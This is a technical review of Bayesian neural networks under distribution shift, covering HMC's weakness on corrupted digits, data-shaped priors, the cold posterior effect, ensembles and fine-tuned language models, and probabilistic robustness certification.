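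The calculation also suggests why such a low temperature helped. If the data do not constrain a weight, a temperature of T multiplies its variance by T. At T = 0.001 the standard deviation is 32 times smaller, so the 7.5 becomes 0.24. Cooling therefore affects these weights in nearly the same way as weight decay.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by adding noise to the digits along chosen directions. HMC and the ordinary network were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most. Noise along the 50 directions in which they vary least reduced HMC's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a general weakness of the HMC samples would have shown up in both tests.

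Convolutional networks have a milder form of the problem. They apply the same small filters all over the image, so no weight is tied to a single border pixel. Instead, the problem depends on whether the pixels within a filter-sized patch follow a fixed pattern. Moving a digit sideways leaves these patches mostly unchanged, and HMC handles such images well, but Gaussian noise breaks the pattern in every patch.

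Small training sets leave more directions unconstrained, so HMC should do worse on them even without corruption. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 66 per cent. With 100 digits, the accuracies were 65 and 74 per cent, and with 1,000 both reached 90 per cent. This is compatible with Raina and Schmah's finding that Bayesian scores help to detect unfamiliar inputs after training on few images. Weights left at the prior make the sampled networks disagree, which helps to detect such inputs but makes predictions worse.

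Izmailov and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without weight decay and found them still competitive, because their weights had started close to zero.

### When the average gets the label wrong

In the two-feature example, the unconstrained weight never changed the predicted label, because it was as likely to raise the score by a given amount as to lower it by that amount. The prediction still got worse. The probability of the correct label fell from 0.98 to 0.58, which raised the log loss from 0.02 to about 0.55.

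A hidden layer can remove this symmetry. Suppose that two ReLU units respond to signs of class 0 and that both are off for a certain image of class 1. The score for class 1 is

2 − max(0, wx₂ − 1) − max(0, w′x₂ − 1)

where x₂ was zero throughout training, so that w and w′ keep their standard normal priors. If a weight is positive, a large x₂ switches its unit on and lowers the score. If the weight is negative, the unit stays off and nothing happens. Random weights can therefore lower the score but never raise it.

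With the same probit link as before, the averaged probability of class 1 is 0.98 at x₂ = 0 and 0.67 at x₂ = 3. At x₂ = 10 it is 0.37, so the predicted label is wrong. A network with weight decay sets both weights to zero and gives 0.98 throughout.

This does not contradict the theorem about cancelling gradients, because the average gradient at x₂ = 0 is still zero. But heavy noise moves an image much further than an attacker is allowed to move it. The harm does not occur in regression with a model that is linear in its weights, because the posterior mean and the most probable weights give the same prediction.

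### Priors shaped by the data

If the prior causes the damage, a different prior might prevent it. Izmailov and colleagues first tried priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which allow more large weights. Some helped with rotated or shifted digits, but none matched ordinary training under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

They then designed a prior called EmpCov, short for "empirical covariance", for the weights of the first layer:

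w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have a prior variance of ασ² + ε, which falls to ε if the inputs never vary in that direction. In the original two-feature example, replacing the prior variance of 1 with an ε of 0.001 would raise the probability of the right class at x₂ = 10 from 0.58 to 0.97. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of image patches.

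EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and brought HMC's accuracy close to a deep ensemble's. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC still did worse than a single ordinary network. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise. It made little difference under brightness and fog, and slightly reduced accuracy on the stripe corruption.

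Brightness and fog need a different remedy because they raise the average pixel value. If a corruption adds c to every pixel, the output of a filter changes by c times the sum of the filter's weights. When that product is large and negative, the ReLU that follows outputs zero everywhere and the feature disappears. Izmailov and colleagues therefore added a prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero. With this prior, the convolutional network matched or beat an ordinarily trained one on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and the edges-only images. The new prior did not help with Gaussian noise, so each of the two priors mainly corrects the kind of corruption that motivated it.

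Neither addresses a feature that varies in training but misleads the model at test time. In another test, ten pixels revealed the label in every training image but not in the test images. A convolutional network sampled with HMC was 64.3 per cent accurate with the usual Gaussian prior and 64.4 per cent with EmpCov, compared with 48.6 per cent for the ordinary network. EmpCov brought no real improvement over the Gaussian prior because the misleading pixels vary a great deal across the training images, so it allows large weights on them.

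EmpCov in effect assumes that a feature which never varied in training is irrelevant. Slavutsky and Blei make nearly the opposite assumption. They describe a logistic regression with two features, one of which is constant in the training data, so the data cannot separate that feature's coefficient from the intercept. They argue that if this feature changes in a new input, the model should become less certain, because the training data contain no evidence of the feature's effect. Their input-dependent prior is meant to produce this uncertainty. It changes little if the new input resembles the training data.

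Ignoring the feature is right when it is a corner pixel that has been brightened. But if every patient in a medical data set received the same dose of a drug, a different dose might matter a great deal. The user therefore has to choose the prior based on what they know about the problem.

### The cold posterior effect

Researchers already doubted the usual posterior before the tests on corrupted images, because it seemed to predict badly even on clean data. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used a stochastic-gradient sampler on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and on a text classifier for IMDB film reviews. At temperature 1, both predicted worse than a single ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, predictions improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and were still better at 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about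 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, some by accident, and they knew of no published work with good results at temperature 1.

The effect is puzzling because a temperature below 1 overcounts the evidence, which should make a correct model worse. The cause could lie in the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. To check the sampling, Wenzel and colleagues generated synthetic data from networks drawn from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. HMC and their less compute-intensive sampler gave similar results, and both did best at temperature 1.

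Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard Gaussian prior on the weights is poor. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue more specifically that common priors imply far noisier labels than those in MNIST or CIFAR-10. If someone relabelled a CIFAR-10 image, the new label would almost always match the old one, so a good model should learn little from the new label. A cold posterior can better represent this low label noise.

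In Gaussian process regression, setting the temperature to any positive T has the same effect as multiplying both the prior variance and the noise variance by T. This leaves the mean prediction unchanged and multiplies its variance by T. A "cold" posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior with different assumptions in this case. Classification has no such exact equivalence.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out that the makers of standard image data sets left out ambiguous images. He models this as a rule that an image enters the data set only if S people independently give it the same label. If each person gives that label with probability p, its likelihood is p^S, so the usual likelihood, p, is wrong for curated labels.

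Suppose one network gives a picture a "cat" probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. With a single "cat" label, the likelihood favours the first network by a factor of 1.5. If three people had to agree on that label, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. The usual likelihood includes only one of the three labels. A temperature of 1/3 raises it to the third power, which accounts for all three.

Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images each classified by about 50 people. He compared 12,500 random images with a curated set of the 12,500 on which people agreed most. Lowering the temperature cut test error by a factor of about three on the curated images, but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones. He also trained on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each. The cold posterior effect was strong when he used one label per image and almost disappeared when he used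 them all. The small improvement on the random galaxies indicates that curation is not the only cause, as Aitchison accepts.

**Data augmentation.** Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment using Wenzel and colleagues' code. They ran it with and without data augmentation, and compared batch normalisation with a substitute that treats each image separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

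| Augmentation | Normalisation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Batch | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| On | Per image | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Off | Batch | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Off | Per image | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling the posterior helped with data augmentation but hurt without it. One possible reason is that the network trains on many augmented versions of each image but the likelihood counts each image once, so a lower temperature may partly correct the undercount. HMC on IMDB, which used no augmentation, was also most accurate at temperature 1 among those tried. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the benefit of cooling is largely an artefact of augmentation.

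This experiment is the clearest of the three tests for CIFAR-10, because one change to the set-up reverses the effect. It does not rule out curation, since changing the labels in Aitchison's experiments also altered the effect. Neither explanation seems to cover every case. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a challenge to both the inference methods and the priors. It cites a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the architecture and that data augmentation does not explain it in all models.

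*Priors Matter* (2025) found a cold posterior effect in Bayesian Q-learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Agents played clearly better at lower temperatures on a group of simple video games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures. Curated labels cannot explain this, because people don't label the data. The paper also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. But a Q-learning agent starts with very little data, so the prior has more influence.

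### Bayes' rule or the model given to it

These explanations are all consistent with Bayes' rule. If the true network is a random draw from the prior and generates the labels as the likelihood describes, predicting with the exact posterior gives the lowest expected log loss achievable from the same data. This also holds for corrupted inputs, provided that the same network determines their labels and the inputs carry no information about its weights. If an exact posterior reliably predicts worse than a simpler method, at least one of these conditions must be false.

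If the prior is poor, replacing it should remove the benefit of cooling. If the labels are curated, the likelihood is wrong, and a low temperature roughly substitutes for the correct likelihood. With naive data augmentation, there is no valid likelihood, so the "posterior" at temperature 1 is not the posterior of any stated model, and its poor predictions are not evidence about proper Bayesian neural networks.

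HMC's failure on noisy digits suggests a problem with the prior. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight makes corner pixels as likely to matter as central ones, which is false for handwritten digits. The mistake does not show up on clean test images because their corner pixels stay black. A model that does best at temperature 1 on familiar data can therefore still need a different prior, or a much lower temperature, when the data change.

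This defence of Bayes' rule is of limited use to an engineer, because the guarantee holds only with a suitable prior. Writing one down for images requires knowing in advance which patterns in the training data will break and whether the broken patterns affect the label. Training an ordinary network with weight decay also amounts to assuming that features which never varied in the training data do not matter, which happens to be right for noise and brightness on handwritten digits.

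## Ensembles and approximate posteriors under distribution shift

On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, HMC was no more accurate than an ordinary network, but several surrogates were clearly better than both. Izmailov and colleagues therefore suggested that better results on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. If so, better inference would make these methods worse under shift.

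### Closeness to HMC

They compared HMC with seven other methods, using the same architecture and training images. They measured how far each method's predictions were from HMC's by total variation, averaged over the test images. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For example, if there are two classes and two methods give an image "cat" probabilities of 0.78 and 0.86, their predictions for that image are 0.08 apart.

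The table gives each method's accuracy and its distance from HMC on clean images. Distance on corrupted images would be a biased measure, because a surrogate that is 8 points more accurate than HMC on those images must label at least 8 per cent of them differently. The last three samplers are variants of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics.

| Method | Distance from HMC, clean images | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
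|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 0.074 | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 0.115 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.136 | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Ordinary network | 0.190 | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Langevin dynamics | 0.110 | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| With momentum | 0.109 | 89.4 | 78.2 |
| With momentum and a cyclical step size | 0.099 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| The same, with steps rescaled for each weight | 0.111 | 87.5 | 73.4 |

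Izmailov and colleagues say that the two cyclical samplers match HMC's predictions more closely and are less robust. This is true of the first, which is closest to HMC and about 2 points less accurate on corrupted images than the simpler samplers. The second is no closer to HMC on clean images than plain Langevin dynamics, but is 5 points less accurate on corrupted ones. The ordinary network is furthest from HMC and does no better than HMC. Distance from the posterior therefore doesn't predict robustness in any simple way.

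On corrupted images, the surrogates are 2 to 8 points more accurate than an ordinary network. The table shows that HMC has no such advantage, so theirs can't come from approximating the posterior. This assumes that HMC's chains represent the posterior well, which is less certain on corrupted images than on clean ones.

### Why trained solutions avoid the noise

In their companion paper, Izmailov and colleagues state that the problem of unconstrained weights does not affect many approximate methods. The exact posterior leaves a first-layer weight on an always-black pixel at its prior, while weight decay shrinks it to zero. What a surrogate does with such a weight depends on how it spreads its samples around the trained value:

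- Every member of a deep ensemble trained with weight decay has a weight near zero, so averaging the members adds no noise.
- SWAG fits its Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. The only force on this weight is the decay, so once it reaches zero it stops moving, and the fitted Gaussian has almost no width there.
- Dropout switches units on and off, but a weight of zero contributes nothing either way.
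- Last-layer methods keep all first-layer weights at their trained values.

A full Laplace approximation is also centred on a trained network, but it does not avoid the problem. The likelihood is flat in the direction of this weight, so the curvature there comes only from the prior, and its inverse is the prior variance.

Mean-field variational inference should also have this problem to some extent. A weight that does not affect the likelihood appears only in the divergence term, which is smallest when the weight's fitted Gaussian equals the prior. For patterns that involve several pixels, however, the mean-field Gaussian can have far too little variance, as in the earlier example of two features that always match. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Izmailov and colleagues also initialized the means at a trained network's weights and chose the initial spread by validation accuracy.

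A narrow spread helps in the earlier example, where the feature x₂ is always zero in training. At x₂ = 10, the exact posterior average gives the right class a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.92 for a surrogate that gives the weight a variance of 0.01 instead of 1.

This explanation fits Langevin dynamics least well. It adds noise to every weight at every step, so a long enough chain should spread an unconstrained weight as widely as the prior does. Yet Langevin dynamics was the most accurate method on corrupted images.

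### Why averaging helps more under shift

Much of the reputation of deep ensembles for robustness comes from Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who found that accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates both fell as the shift grew, and that ensembles were generally among the most robust methods. Izmailov and colleagues based their corrupted-image test on this study. Seligmann and colleagues (2023) tested realistic shifts and found that averaging over several separately trained solutions often improved accuracy and calibration, although the gains depended on the task and architecture.

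Such gains do not require the networks to come from a posterior. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, use an identity that holds for any K predictions q₁, …, q_K with average q̄, and any true distribution p over the labels:

(1/K) Σₖ KL(p ‖ qₖ) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

The left side is the average error of the members. The first term on the right is the error of their averaged prediction, so Δ is the reduction in error from averaging. This reduction is zero if the members agree and positive otherwise.

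Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 to the correct label on a familiar input. Averaging these probabilities gives a log loss 0.0004 lower than the networks' mean log loss. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 on an unfamiliar input, the reduction is 0.26. Networks that disagree more on unfamiliar inputs can therefore gain more from averaging there, however they were produced.

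In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in electrical recordings of sleeping rodents. They trained networks on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice to label each four-second window as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They then tested the networks on new recordings of ordinary mice and on five shifted groups: mice with narcolepsy, three groups of mice from outside laboratories, and rats. These are natural shifts, in which the animals, equipment and human scorers may all change at once.

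The comparison covered nine approximate methods on two architectures: U-Sleep, a convolutional network, and CNN-GRU, which adds a recurrent layer. The main measure of accuracy was macro F1, which averages over the three stages a score that penalizes both missed windows and false alarms. On familiar recordings, a single network scored 89.7 with U-Sleep and 90.5 with CNN-GRU, and the best method reached 91.9 on both. The table gives selected results on the shifted groups. Detection is the AUROC for telling shifted recordings from familiar ones by their average entropy.

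| Method | U-Sleep: F1 | Log loss | Detection | CNN-GRU: F1 | Log loss | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.0 | 0.481 | 0.72 | 77.1 | 0.423 | 0.75 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 76.0 | 0.481 | 0.72 | 77.1 | 0.423 | 0.75 |
| Mean-field variational | 79.6 | 0.415 | 0.71 | 77.4 | 0.390 | 0.73 |
| Langevin dynamics | 80.6 | 0.362 | 0.78 | 78.7 | 0.375 | 0.76 |
| SWA | 78.0 | 0.435 | 0.80 | 77.2 | 0.396 | 0.84 |
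| SWAG | 79.2 | 0.376 | 0.82 | 78.8 | 0.361 | 0.83 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 82.1 | 0.299 | 0.81 | 79.7 | 0.347 | 0.81 |
| MultiSWA | 82.2 | 0.315 | 0.83 | 77.7 | 0.382 | 0.85 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.5 | 0.311 | 0.83 | 78.9 | 0.352 | 0.84 |

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) produces a single network by averaging the weights reached near the end of training. MultiSWA averages the predictions of ten such networks, and MultiSWAG averages the predictions of ten SWAG approximations.

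The ensemble improved F1 by 6.1 points with U-Sleep but by only 2.6 with CNN-GRU, so the benefit depends on the architecture. Single U-Sleep networks also varied widely between training runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.4 points either side of the mean. Last-layer Laplace made no difference to the results at the number of digits reported, probably because over three million labelled windows leave little uncertainty about the final layer's weights.

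Temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by one constant to correct its confidence, reduced U-Sleep's log loss on the shifted groups only from 0.481 to 0.460. The ensemble's log loss was 0.299, so its advantage came from more than a uniform reduction in confidence. Sørensen and colleagues had no HMC reference, so they could not check whether the better methods were closer to the posterior.

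### Spread around each ensemble member

Jordahn and colleagues (2025) found in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that restoring the spread of plausible weights around each member of a deep ensemble can improve results on unfamiliar data but worsen them on familiar data. If the ensemble's benefit came from approximating the posterior, restoring this spread should help on both.

The sleep recordings allow a similar comparison, because MultiSWAG is MultiSWA with spread added around each network. For CNN-GRU, the spread reduced log loss on the shifted groups from 0.382 to 0.352 but raised it slightly on familiar recordings, from 0.133 to 0.136. For U-Sleep, it made almost no difference on either. Sørensen and colleagues rank MultiSWAG first by log loss across all groups and both architectures, although the plain ensemble had the lowest average log loss on the shifted groups.

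One explanation is that the spread mainly lowers confidence. Suppose it lowers the right label's probability from 0.98 to 0.95 when the network is right, and raises it from 0.02 to 0.05 when the network is wrong. The average log loss then rises by 0.01 if the network errs on 2 per cent of inputs, but falls by 0.16 if it errs on 20 per cent. A method can lower confidence in this way without approximating a posterior.

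Hülskamp and colleagues compared the two sources of variety on prior-data fitted networks. Such a network takes a table of labelled examples as input and predicts the label of a new row without further training. Its developers train it on many synthetic tables drawn from a prior, so that its output approximates the posterior predictive for that prior. In a test case where Hülskamp and colleagues could compute a reference by sampling, the network's output was very close to it.

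The network's weights are still uncertain after training, and two networks trained on different synthetic tables disagree on some rows. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore averaged over the weights using deep ensembles, variational learning and stochastic-gradient sampling. With almost unlimited synthetic data, the exact posterior would concentrate on the best-fitting weights, so they used tempered posteriors to keep some spread.

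The averages were tested on 30 real classification tasks, which are already a shift from the synthetic tables used for training. Those training tables had at most 1,024 rows, so the tests also included inputs of 10,000 rows. The table gives the range of relative improvements in log score across four network sizes.

| Method | Compared with | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Its average member | 1.7 to 3.1% | 1.8 to 2.8% |
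| Variational, 64 samples | The network at the mean weights | 0.2 to 2.5% | −0.2 to 0.0% |
| Sampling around each member | The deep ensemble | 0.1 to 0.4% | 0.1 to 0.4% |

Variational learning lost its benefit on inputs longer than any in training, but the ensemble kept most of its benefit. Sampling weights around each ensemble member added little in either case, so for these networks most of the gain comes from training separate networks.

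### Accuracy, calibration and detection

A method can improve accuracy or calibration without getting better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. On the sleep recordings, mean-field inference raised U-Sleep's F1 by 3.6 points and reduced its log loss, but its detection score was slightly lower than the single network's. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was 6 points more accurate than HMC on corrupted images but slightly worse at detecting images from other data sets.

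Somnotate and Spindle, two older sleep-scoring programs, are a more extreme case. They detected shifted recordings better than every neural method in the table, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88, but their log losses on those recordings, 0.863 and 0.676, were far worse than any in the table. High entropy on unfamiliar recordings makes those recordings easy to detect even when the predicted probabilities are wrong.

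A better detection score does not always mean that a model's uncertainty identifies its wrong answers. Sørensen and colleagues also rejected each model's most uncertain windows and averaged the error rate on the rest over all rejection rates. For CNN-GRU, SWA improved detection from 0.75 to 0.84 but raised this average error from 5.5 to 6.4 per cent. The deep ensemble reduced the average error from 5.5 to 3.6 per cent for CNN-GRU and from 5.4 to 2.7 per cent for U-Sleep.

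SWA achieves most of SWAG's improvement in shift detection on both architectures, even though it is a single network and has no disagreement between networks to measure. This shared benefit must come from the trained solution itself rather than from disagreement. Part of it may be due to extra training, since SWA continued from the already trained single network.

None of the methods reliably improved detection of windows on which two human scorers disagreed. The AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.77, and separating epistemic from data uncertainty did not help consistently. These windows may be inherently ambiguous, in which case averaging over more networks would probably not help.

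Expected calibration error, log loss and AUROC measure different things, and log loss depends on both calibration and accuracy. A claim that a surrogate is "more robust under shift" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### An ensemble or a larger network?

Abe and colleagues (2022) found that a larger single network with the same accuracy as an ensemble has equally good uncertainty estimates. This challenges the idea that ensembles offer a benefit that single networks do not. If the finding holds generally, an ensemble is one way to improve accuracy, and its robustness needs no Bayesian explanation.

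Results from prior-data fitted networks partly support them. Hülskamp and colleagues found that at 1,000 rows, an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next size up. The four sizes had about 1.5, 2, 7.5 and 9 million weights, and the ensembles of the three smaller sizes had eight members each. One network of 9 million weights therefore did about as well as eight networks of 7.5 million, which total 60 million, so the larger network needed far fewer weights to reach about the same score.

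But larger networks still gained from averaging. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight networks of 27.5 million weights each, the full size of the leading model TabICLv2. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and 13 regression data sets in one benchmark. When the networks grew from 1.5 to 9 million weights, the share of predictions on which members disagreed fell only from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that extra size mainly corrects errors that all members share, whereas averaging corrects those that differ between members.

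The full-size ensemble performed about as well as the official TabICLv2 model on classification, with a rating of 1,552 compared with 1,575. Each of its eight members trained for 27.5 per cent as many steps as the official model, so together they needed 2.2 times as many. Training them in parallel took 0.37 times as long, but prediction requires running all eight networks. An ensemble can therefore make sense for someone with many machines and little time for training, even if it is no better than one well-trained network.

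Some evidence suggests that an ensemble's robustness is not just a by-product of its accuracy on familiar data. In the sleep study, SWA and the deep ensemble had almost the same F1 on familiar recordings with U-Sleep (91.5 and 91.7), but the ensemble had a lower log loss on the shifted groups (0.299 against 0.435). With CNN-GRU, the ensemble was slightly less accurate than SWA on familiar recordings and more accurate on shifted ones, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. These results only indirectly test the claim by Abe and colleagues, because SWA produces a network the same size as one ensemble member. A direct test would train a larger single network to match the ensemble's accuracy on familiar data, then compare the two on every shifted group.

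It is also unclear whether larger networks disagree less. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured the average mutual information of image classifiers of different sizes. For ResNets with 12 to 60 million weights, mutual information rose with size under a variational method but not under Monte Carlo dropout. For vision transformers with dropout, it fell with size, but the power-law exponents were smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so doubling the number of weights reduced it by at most 13 per cent.

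Rosso and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found that average uncertainty followed power laws on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Many of these fits use only four training sets, the largest four times the size of the smallest, so extrapolating far beyond them is risky. The direction of the trend also depended on the training method. Epistemic uncertainty rose with more data when they combined dropout with a method that favours flat regions of the loss. A posterior normally narrows with more data, so this uncertainty seems to reflect the training method more than the posterior.

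### Fine-tuned language models

For large language models, training several full networks is usually too expensive, so most Bayesian methods treat only a small set of added weights as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

W + (α/r)BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 9, the correction has about 74,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning on a small data set often makes such models overconfident.

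*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed A and B with random matrices. For each, it draws a small random matrix, passes it through a learned function so that its distribution need not be Gaussian, and projects it up to the size of A or B. Variational inference fits these distributions during training, and the model averages the predictions from several draws. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and prediction with four draws takes about 2.8 times as long.

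They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They tested it on two other sets of science questions (ARC) and on four subjects from MMLU, a broad examination benchmark. The table gives expected calibration error in per cent. The Laplace approximation covers the LoRA weights of an already fine-tuned model.

| Test questions | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
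|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC, harder | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC, easier | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA is better calibrated than Laplace on three of the shifted sets and worse on the other three, including the two closest to the training questions. Temperature scaling, which uses a single network, removes about half or more of the calibration error on five of the six. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model so overconfident that almost any way of lowering its confidence helps. These gains are therefore weak evidence that a method approximates the posterior well.

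Accuracy changed much less. Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on most of the shifted sets, but on engineering it scored 37.5 per cent, against 41.2 for ordinary LoRA. Some of these differences may be noise. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer has the highest score, yet its reported accuracy on engineering is 44.4 per cent, 3.2 points above ordinary LoRA's, so the two figures must come from different models or test conditions.

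Even after these corrections, the probabilities can be poor. On the law questions, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest log loss of any method, at 1.42, but this was still worse than the 1.39 that would come from giving each of the four answers a probability of 25 per cent.

In this test, Lin and colleagues included an ensemble of checkpoints saved during training, but not a deep ensemble. On the shifted sets, the checkpoint ensemble's calibration error was between 12 and 33 per cent, lower than ordinary LoRA's but much higher than Laplace's. Checkpoints from one run may make predictions too similar for averaging to be useful, so this result is weak evidence of how separately trained adapters would perform.

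Rosso and colleagues tried another Laplace approximation over LoRA weights, on the language model Phi-2. The approximation's uncertainty stayed about the same regardless of how much data they used for fine-tuning. They attribute this to the vast amount of text the model was pretrained on. The approximation treats the pretrained weights as certain, so it cannot represent uncertainty about what the model learned from that text.

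## Provable bounds and adversarial training for Bayesian networks

Certification proves that a network is safe, meaning that no change to its input within a stated limit can make its output unacceptable. A failed attack does not prove this, because a different attack might succeed. A Bayesian neural network is harder to certify than an ordinary one because it has a distribution of weights, and because "safe" can refer either to the individual networks in that distribution or to their average output.

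### Safe networks and safe averages

Let T be a region of inputs, such as every image within ε of a given digit, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs, such as those that give the right class the highest probability. A network is safe if its output stays in S for every input in T. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two guarantees. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a safe network:

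P_safe = P(f(x; w) ∈ S for every x in T | D)

Decision robustness means that the decision based on the averaged prediction stays in S for every x in T.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose there are two classes and three networks with equal posterior probability. The attacker can make one of three changes to the input, and each lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.1 in a different network while leaving it at 0.9 in the other two. No network is safe against all three changes, so P_safe is zero, but the averaged probability never falls below 0.63 and the predicted label stays correct. Now suppose two networks always give the correct class a probability of 0.55, and one change lowers the third network's probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Two thirds of the networks are safe, but the average falls to 0.40 and the predicted label is wrong.

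A stricter definition of safety connects the two guarantees. Suppose a safe network must always assign the right class a probability of at least 0.6. If 90 per cent of the posterior is safe, the average probability for that class is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is above 0.5 and so enough to keep the label when there are two classes.

### Estimating the share of safe networks

Every draw from the posterior is an ordinary network, and software for verifying ordinary networks already exists. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore estimated P_safe as one would estimate the bias of a coin. They drew a network, ran a verifier on it, recorded whether it was safe, and repeated. The Chernoff bound gives a sufficient number of draws:

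n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the probability of exceeding it. Cardelli and colleagues set both to 0.075, which requires 292 networks. Setting both to 0.01 would require 26,492. They report an average of two minutes per image, so the more precise estimate would take about three hours.

The method saves some of this work by checking after each sampled network whether it can stop. A tighter bound applies if nearly all the networks are safe or nearly all are unsafe. At the same precision, 181 networks are enough once the sample indicates that the share of safe networks is above 0.9.

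Cardelli and colleagues used the method to compare HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout on a network with 512 hidden units, trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. The verifier was too slow for whole images, so they allowed changes only to the pixels in one small part of each digit. As the permitted change grew, the share of safe networks fell gradually for HMC and variational inference. For dropout it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, as if the sampled networks were nearly the same. This is evidence that they vary too little, which is consistent with dropout's "holes" of false confidence. The result does not show that HMC is more robust, since an abrupt drop can occur at a larger permitted change than a gradual one.

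For all ten digits and for traffic signs, FGSM and PGD attacks on each sampled network replaced the verifier. Dropout withstood weak attacks best, while HMC did relatively better against strong ones and was the safest method on traffic signs. A network counts as safe whenever the attack fails, so these figures are not certificates. The HMC samples are also doubtful as a reference, because each one used only five steps of size 0.01 and the network classified only about 87 per cent of MNIST digits correctly.

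### Adding up boxes of weights

A statistical estimate can be wrong with probability γ. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) developed a four-step method for computing a lower bound on P_safe that is certain to hold for the distribution the method analyses.

1. Draw a setting of the weights and build a box around it by allowing each weight to vary within an interval.
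2. Pass the input region and the weight box through the network together, layer by layer, and compute an interval that must contain every possible output.
3. Keep the box if that interval lies entirely within S, since every network in the box is then safe.
4. Repeat, and add up the probability of the boxes kept, without counting any overlap twice.

Suppose a model has one weight w and outputs the score wx. The fitted distribution for w is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the input x can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, and a score above 1 is safe. Take the range, or box, of weights from 1.5 to 2.5. Its scores lie between 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and 2.5 × 1.2 = 3, so the whole box is safe. It holds 68.3 per cent of the probability. The box from 2.5 to 3.5 is also safe and adds 15.7 per cent, so the probability that a weight drawn from the distribution is safe for every allowed input is at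 least 0.84. The true value is 0.93, because every weight above 1.25 is safe. The box from 1 to 1.5 is left out of the bound because only half of it is safe, but smaller boxes could include some of that half.

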